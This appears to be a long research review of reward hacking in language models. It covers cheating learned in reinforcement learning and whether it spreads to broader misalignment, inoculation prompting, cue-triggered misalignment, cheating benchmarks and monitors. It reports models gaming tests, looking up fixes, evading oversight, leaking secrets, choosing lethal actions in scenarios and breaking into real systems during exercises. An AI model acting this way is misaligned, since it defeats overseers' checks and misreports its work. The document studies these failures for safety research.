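Other researchers tried to find out what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, the two open models from the grader-gap experiment, by reinforcement learning alone on a large and varied set of hackable programming environments. Nobody told the models beforehand that the loopholes existed.

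Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more than the untrained models in environments not used in their training. One test made it possible to take more processors than the rules allowed. Cheating on that test rose steadily over training, and some of it used methods the researchers hadn't expected.

But the cheating didn't spread evenly. In some unfamiliar environments, the models tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task with a flaw in its scoring, the model seldom looked for a flaw, but exploited it when it did. Both models cheated much more on software tasks than on others.

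Almost no misbehaviour worse than cheating appeared. The researchers ran six tests that Anthropic had used in 2025, covering behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, and scores stayed near zero. Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed a test about disrupting a monitor, but it had also done so before training. The researchers also tried to provoke a change of character by adding a prompt during training that called cheating one of the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model. Cheating under that prompt meant defying an instruction to be good, and that defiance might have generalised. Reward and cheating dipped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores did not change.

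The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks but only a slight inclination to use them. This may understate the change in gpt-oss-120b, because a copy trained to cheat on programming tasks also became much more likely to follow a grader's preferences about Python style.

### From small harms to larger ones

A third group used supervised fine-tuning and found that cheating readily spread to more harmful cases. It had language models write 8,993 tasks in which an AI agent could raise its reward by acting unethically. Each prompt explained how the reward would be calculated and made clear that the misconduct was forbidden. The harm from cheating varied from minor, such as a weather forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes, to serious, such as a forged eviction notice.

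After fine-tuning on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1 cheated successfully 78% of the time on tasks where cheating required serious harm, up from 28%. A separate run trained GPT-4.1 only on tasks without oversight, and the model's success rate on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini changed less.

So what a model learns from small harms can carry over to large ones, at least between tasks with the same design. Hacker-Opus similarly went from cheating in training to attacking other organisations' systems. But every prompt in the experiment described a grader, so it can't show whether the cheating would spread to a conversation without one. The tasks were also imperfect. When people checked a sample, 88% of the hackable ones worked as intended.

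Without extra training, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini cheated on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on fewer than 10%. The lower rates may be partly because the models detected that they were in a test.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree most about whether misbehaviour spreads beyond cheating to a model's general character.

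| Experiment | Training | General misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, GPT-4o, 2025 | Supervised, on flawed programs | Yes, in 20% of answers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Reinforcement learning on real programming environments, after documents or a prompt about the cheats | Yes, on all its tests |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Much the same method, with open models and simpler environments | Inconsistent between models and runs |
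| Reinforcement learning alone, 2026 | Varied hackable programming environments, no hints | Almost none |
| Hacker-Opus, 2026 | Reinforcement learning on 80 hackable production environments | None found without a grader |

The choice of model doesn't explain much of this. When the researchers who had used only reinforcement learning instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on bad examples, both models became broadly misaligned.

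The training method therefore looks more important, although the examples also differed. Reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own attempts, which usually come with reasoning that gives an innocent justification. An attempt with such a justification is weaker evidence of bad character than a bad answer copied from someone else with no explanation.

Documents about the loopholes, which the model reads before it starts to cheat, may also cause misbehaviour to spread. They may teach it to treat many separate tricks as one thing, "reward hacking", which people's writing associates with untrustworthy AI. But Anthropic's 2025 experiment also produced general misbehaviour when a prompt replaced the documents, so they can't be essential.

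Misbehaviour might also spread less when the cheats vary. A model that needs a different trick for each task may learn only those tricks, whereas repeating one trick thousands of times may teach a model that it is a cheater. The researchers who suggest this say they thought of it after seeing their results.

The pretraining view offers another explanation. Since 2025, people have written a lot about coding agents that cheat on tests but are otherwise helpful. A newer model that learns to cheat may therefore come to resemble those agents, whereas the only cheaters an older model could resemble were villains. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could do so by filtering such writing out of the pretraining text.

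General misbehaviour may also be less common than published results suggest. One researcher says that several private attempts to produce it by reinforcement learning failed and were never published.

### One character or several

If a model can attack a company for a high score and then refuse a harmful request from a user, it may not have a single Assistant character. One author proposed in August 2026 that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each context, whichever character is most likely to earn reward there, and called the result *split personas*. A character here includes values and beliefs, such as the belief that the current environment is a simulation. The author is fairly confident in the proposal but says it is far from proven.

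The mechanism depends on the mixture of training data, and two parameters are enough to show how it could work. Let

log-odds of misbehaving = a + b × cue,

where the cue is 1 if the task looks like a graded exercise and 0 if it doesn't. Start with a = −4.6 and b = 0, so that the model misbehaves 1% of the time everywhere. Now train it on bad examples that all contain the cue. As in the film-review model, the slope for each parameter is the same error times its input, so a and b rise together. Good examples without the cue change only a, because b is multiplied by 0.

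| Training | Misbehaviour without the cue | Misbehaviour with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Bad examples until the rate with the cue reaches 90% | 23% | 90% |
| The same bad examples, then good ones until the rate without the cue is back to 1% | 1% | 23% |
| Good and bad examples together, until the model fits both | 1% | 90% |

Training on bad examples alone makes some of the misbehaviour spread everywhere. Mixing in good examples removes this general part, and b has to grow to 6.8 to compensate, so the misbehaviour depends entirely on the cue. Real training runs always mix many kinds of data, so on this account we should expect misbehaviour to depend on cues.

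A rival explanation is reward-seeking, in which a single character works out what each grader wants and provides it. Both explanations fit Hacker-Opus. One suggested test is to take a model that reasons a lot about graders and reward it for using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. If the model then reasons that the grader wants simple language, it is probably using a general idea of what graders want. If it switches style without mentioning the grader, it is more likely to have learned a separate habit or character.

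*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* tries to move a model between characters directly. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, with a script checking the answer in one prompt and a person checking it in the other. They averaged the differences in the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and added or subtracted the result while the model worked. Steering it towards "a script will check this" made it more willing to let a person die in one invented workplace scenario and to leak secrets in another. It also became more power-seeking and violent in text adventure games. The researchers argue that beliefs about reward can't easily explain this, because there is no obvious reason an automatic checker would reward killing. They suggest that the model may start to treat the situation as a game to exploit ruthlessly.

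The evidence is mixed. The same push made the model less deceptive in the adventure games and slightly better behaved in a blackmail scenario. The opposite push, towards a human grader, made the model play chess more fairly, but the model also cheated more on a set of impossible programming tasks and seemed to become more sycophantic.

A reader also noticed that the prompts had changed two things at once. The scripts checked whether an answer was correct, while the people judged its overall quality. The reader separated the two and repeated some of the tests. In the scenario with a death, the model chose the lethal action this often:

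| What the steering changed | Pushed away from automatic grading | Pushed towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the original | 14% | 84% |
| Only who grades (person or machine) | 32% | 74% |
| Only what is graded (overall quality or correctness) | 22% | 92% |
| A random direction | 54% | 36% |

The standard used to judge behaviour may therefore matter as much as who is judging. The original direction also had almost no overlap with a direction separating ruthless from ethical behaviour, which makes it less likely that the researchers had simply found a general direction for bad character. But such tests are noisy, since even the random direction lowered the rate in the leaking scenario from 94% to 48%. The results also come from one fairly small model, and steering may produce states that no ordinary prompt would.

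John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes between automatic tests and rubric graders in a way that fits these results reasonably well. A model that can guess what an automatic test checks can do whatever it takes to pass, whereas a complicated rubric mostly rewards doing what the user would want. Schulman suspects that most of coding agents' ordinary helpfulness comes from rubric grading. If everyday requests resemble that kind of training more than an automatic test, a model could be dangerous on test-like tasks and pleasant in everyday use without any safety training having failed.

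### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If misbehaviour spreads because of what it implies about the model's character, developers might stop the spread by changing what it implies. Inoculation prompting does this by telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is allowed, or even wanted. Developers leave this statement out when people use the model.

Inoculation tries to turn every bad example into a requested one, and in the earlier example with three characters, requested insecure code did not make the malicious character more likely. Inoculation should also work for a simpler reason, which is that it leaves training much less to change. If the prompt alone raises the probability of the bad answer to 90%, the error is about a tenth of what it would be if the model had started near zero.

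Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation cut the general misbehaviour by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 experiment (MacDiarmid and colleagues), and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Dubiński's team tested whether inoculation and two other remedies had removed the misbehaviour or whether a cue could still trigger it. They call misbehaviour that appears only with a cue *conditional misalignment*.

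One remedy is to dilute the bad examples. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure programs and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time, respectively. But asking for the answer as a Python string brought back the broad misbehaviour, even though the questions weren't about programming. With only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

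A subtler version trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which one in five was for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained about being bored on a fishing trip, rather than about being bored on a road trip.

Training on good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the Python format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the format. In the two-parameter example, too, the cue is weaker when the good examples come later.

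To test inoculation, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time in response to the special answer format, whereas in nine out of ten inoculated runs they almost never did. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying also brought the persona back in some runs, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only wording very close to it brought the persona back.

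These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which may exaggerate the problem. In another test, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if it had written them itself. Including written reasoning also lowered the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning normally uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, so inoculation may leave weaker cues there, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning.

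In reinforcement learning, a fix can remove misbehaviour in some contexts but leave it in others. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, safety training on conversations removed the misbehaviour from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

### What a clean test covers

A model with conditional misalignment can pass a large safety test even if the test is run correctly. Suppose a cue appears in one request in a thousand, and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those cases. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 78% chance of finding no misbehaviour. If people send the model ten million requests a day, it will misbehave about 2,500 times. Just 20 test requests containing the cue would have a 99.7% chance of exposing the problem, but the testers would have to know the cue.

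Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

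Split personas would explain the insistence if training had only ever rewarded models for treating such settings as simulated. The training records give this limited support. Anthropic found the same biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

Building the missing test afterwards was only partly informative. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so it is hard to tell what they would do to a real company.

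Tests can miss everyday faults as well as rare ones. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest that the models are very well aligned, but the author, a heavy user, often finds them misaligned in practice. This is only one person's impression.

Testers are more likely to find the misbehaviour if they ask the same question with and without a grader, as a conversation and as a long task, and in plain text and in code. Developers can also search their own training data for likely cues. Outside evaluators who haven't seen that data have to guess the cues. For example, few would have thought to test whether telling a model never to adopt an unexpected character would make it call itself Hitler.

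## Do better graders and more capable models reduce the failures?

Developers who find a model misbehaving can repair the grader that rewarded the misbehaviour. They can also hope that a more capable model will better understand what people want. On the objective view, repairing graders should remove most failures, but on the generalisation view, broader or different training examples should help more.

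Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. A weak model may exploit a flawed reward only in crude ways, such as padding its answers, while a stronger one can fabricate convincing reasoning, exploit a judge's biases or rewrite the tests. But a stronger model can also do more tasks honestly, so it has less incentive to cheat.

To see how these effects combine, suppose a model always tries to do the task honestly first and looks for an exploit only when that fails.

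| Model | Tasks it can do honestly | Exploits it finds when honest work fails | Cheats per 100 ordinary tasks | Cheats per 100 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 10% | 6 | 10 |
| Middling | 80% | 60% | 12 | 60 |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | 4.5 | 90 |

As models become more capable, cheating rises and then falls on ordinary tasks, but it only rises on impossible tasks because honest work never succeeds. Two careful teams could therefore test the same three models on different tasks and reach opposite conclusions about whether greater capability reduces cheating.

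### How often models cheat

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that no model can pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing problems to contradict the written description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicts with another. They told the model to follow the description and not to alter the tests, so any pass involves cheating. In one case, GPT-5 satisfied two contradictory tests by creating an object that counted as equal to every string.

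Other researchers use tasks that a model can do honestly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined features. The researchers then subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. The standard and harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark can also be done honestly.

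Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own coding model, audited other developers' models as well as its own in June 2026. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how an auditing model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to identify those in which Opus had found the official fix instead of working one out. Cursor then removed the project's history, blocked most internet access and repeated the tests. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks and counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies.

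| Measurement | Models and results | More cheating in more capable models? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 cheated on 76% of realistic tasks with one altered test, 54% with conflicting tests, and 2.9% of short puzzles with one altered test | Generally yes, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Visible and held-back tests (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points | No, stronger models had smaller gaps |
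| Standard and harder tasks (Thaman) | GPT-4o rose from 0.9% to 4.1%, o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2% | Depends on the developer |
| Looking up the fix (Jain) | 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes at its highest effort setting | Yes for newer Claude models, with generally smaller effects in GPT models |
| Long software tasks (METR) | GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same tools; METR gives no percentage | One model can't show a trend |

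### Why the measurements disagree

Task difficulty has opposite effects in two of these experiments. In Thaman's, every model cheated more when honest work took longer (typically 23 tool calls instead of 12). Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. The two results are compatible because cheating seems to depend on how hard honest work is compared with the exploit. Thaman made honest work harder without changing the exploits. In an impossible task, honest work always fails, so making the task more complicated mainly makes the exploit harder, since even a model that cheats may have to understand the code.

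The studies also use different measures. Zhao and colleagues' gap between visible and held-back test scores includes honest failures. One typical database program could join tables and group rows separately but failed when a query needed both. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-back ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A model that programs better would have a smaller gap even if it were no more honest, so the trend they found doesn't contradict the evidence that stronger models cheat more on impossible tasks.

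Programmers ordinarily look up published fixes, but doing so ruins a test of whether the model can find the fix itself. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks. It retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 55 of every 100 tasks. When Cursor blocked the usual routes to the fixes, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could evidently solve many of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. This differs from the invented example, where models cheat only after honest work fails.

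Capability alone can't explain the differences between developers. In Thaman's standard tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same success rate (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 cheated 11.8% of the time and Opus never did. Anthropic's models don't always do better, though. On another of Cursor's tests, blocking the usual routes lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points at its highest effort setting and by 3.8 points at a lower one, while GPT-5.5 lost only 3.4 points. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on the main test, the most of any model in the study, so the audit is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors.

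Cheating can also distort measures of capability. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. When a graph plots cheating against benchmark scores, cheating may therefore have affected the scores too.

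### What better graders and clearer exits achieve

Thaman hardened the test environments by protecting the files that affect scoring, giving models access to fewer files, randomising intermediate results and checking each step. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This supports the objective view, because nobody had to retrain the models or make them more honest. But the models may have been as willing to cheat as before, and the hardening covers only exploits Thaman had thought of.

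Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero. It also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and avoided most of this drop in performance, but models could still write code that recognised particular tests.

Some models cheated much less when they were given a way to decline the task. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on realistic tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. On short puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% with the loosest prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Asking a model not to cheat worked much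 less well when METR tried it in 2025. One possible reason is that these instructions gave the model an acceptable way to finish when it was stuck, which a bare prohibition does not.

More thorough tests had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues gave agents some visible tests that combined features, as the held-back tests did. For a database program, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. For a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, the gap rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed. A better grader helps when the model could do the work but had no incentive to do it, but it can't give the model an ability it lacks.

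In the same compiler task, a search procedure kept whatever scored best on the visible tests. One agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which the procedure kept because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the held-back ones. This is over-optimisation without any change to the model's parameters. A more capable agent would have improved the outcome only if it had written a compiler that scored above 97% on the visible tests.

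### When checking becomes the hard part

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) argues that coding agents are becoming an exception to the common assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one. An agent can produce a large program quickly, but someone still has to check that it does what the user wanted, including things the user never wrote down.

A good grader can score the millions of attempts made in training, measures what people really want, and stays accurate when a model is trained on its scores. Existing graders tend to meet two of these three requirements. Tests run quickly and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Language models can judge more of it at the scale training needs, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts are the most reliable, but they can't review millions of attempts.

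In the team's experiments, when a model judged websites from their code and screenshots, the model in training wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the finished site in a browser didn't have this weakness. The team also used professional programmers' reactions as a training signal. The programmers knew what they had asked for, but most of their replies contained little information about quality. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

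For ordinary programming tasks, the team added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as searching for the official fix. During training, a reviewing agent looked for new tricks and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The results, averaged over three benchmarks, were:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected exploit | 40.2% | 60.5% |
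| Passed with a detected exploit | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. The rise in honest-looking passes suggests that the model had been learning to cheat on tasks it could have learned to do properly. But the team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the improvement, so any exploit the monitor missed counts as an honest pass. The result would be much stronger if a separate audit confirmed it.

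Such audits get harder as the tasks get harder. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to detect cheating in attempts that had passed tests that were impossible to pass honestly. The models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on realistic software tasks. In one missed case, the cheating model had justified its change as preserving compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted that justification.

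People make mistakes in checking too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the company's recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Checking is also a problem outside software tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds that the difficulty of verifying what agents have done often limits them more than their ability does.

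The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve, so graders must improve alongside them. Improving graders is sensible, but the claim about fixed rewards is too broad. A sound proof checker still accepts only valid proofs when a model gets better at mathematics, as long as the model can't tamper with it. The argument is strongest for tasks where people can't write down everything they want, which include most of the work they would like to give an agent.

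### Systematic and erratic failures

Better graders help most with errors that a model makes consistently. To see why, suppose the true answer to a question is 10 and two models each answer it four times.

| | Answers | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic model | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Erratic model | 7, 13, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

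Bias is the difference between the average answer and the true one. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. For the erratic model, the squared distances are 9, 9, 4 and 4, which average 6.5. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Averaging the erratic model's answers gives exactly 10, while averaging the systematic model's answers still gives 12. So repeated attempts can expose or reduce erratic errors, but they make a systematic error look more trustworthy. Always exploiting the same flaw in a grader is a systematic fault, while sometimes losing track of a long task is an erratic one.

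Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to ask how more capable systems are likely to fail. They define error-incoherence as

variance / (bias² + variance),

which is 0 for the systematic model above and 1 for the erratic one. They generally ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on KL divergence, because the answers are probabilities over options.

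The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were considerably more erratic in the longer attempts. Model size had a less consistent effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

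Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. They think this makes research on reward hacking and goal misspecification relatively more important.

A rise in error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic in absolute terms. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1.5, total error drops from 8 to 2 while error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. The better model is less variable as well as less biased, but more of its remaining error comes from variance.

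A model may reason for longer on an attempt because it is already confused, so the finding about long reasoning doesn't show that length causes the erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues found that giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence, which fits this explanation better than the idea that longer reasoning causes the errors.

A more serious problem with applying the result to reward hacking is that, on the software tasks, the researchers measured error by which tests an attempt failed. A model that cheated its way through every test would have no error, systematic or erratic. A model that used a different trick each time to get a high score could also look inconsistent to someone comparing its methods, even though its aim never changed. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents took different steps towards the same aim of finding out how their test was scored.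 The study is good evidence about how models get questions wrong, but much weaker evidence about whether they will pursue wrong goals.

### Fixes found by automated researchers

More capable models might also reduce failures by doing the research needed to fix them. In August 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data that would improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities.

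The best methods substantially reduced the target failures. The improvements also held on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in audits of multi-turn conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. These checks matter because agents that optimise benchmark scores could easily find fixes that work only on those benchmarks. The results suggest that changing the training data and method can produce improvements that generalise, as someone who puts generalisation first would hope. The objective still mattered, because the agents needed good measures of each failure to work towards.

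The agents' best methods also did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. But each person had only up to eight hours to develop a method in a single attempt, with little chance to learn from failures, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the same people could do in several months.

"Well-characterized" in the title means that researchers already knew what these ten failures looked like and had tests for them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about work that has no such test, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a new system is safe. It argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. In the numerical example, a hundred agents that all answer 12 would agree and still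 be wrong. If people trusted that agreement, they could become more confident in a model's safety without the model being any safer.

### Separating the grader, the examples and the model

Most of the evidence compares finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else. For a more decisive experiment, researchers could train several sizes of one model family, independently varying whether the grader's known flaws are repaired and whether the training tasks are narrow or diverse. They would then test every version on new tasks, only some of which can be completed honestly. People who hadn't helped build the training graders would judge the results and record deliberate exploits separately from honest mistakes.

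If repairing the grader removed most of the cheating even after narrow training, and cheating stayed low on unfamiliar tasks, that would strongly support the objective view. If the repair worked only on tasks like those in training, while training on varied tasks reduced cheating on unfamiliar ones, that would favour the generalisation view. Comparing model sizes under the repaired grader would show whether capability helps once the known flaws are gone, and comparing them under the flawed grader would show how much capability adds to the harm.

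The researchers would also have to look for concealed cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, much of which was quite open, but METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. To check, researchers could plant exploits and record their use outside the model's environment, then compare those records with what the ordinary monitor catches. If the monitor caught less cheating as models grew more capable, but the recorded amount didn't fall, the apparent improvement would come from the monitor missing more of the cheating.
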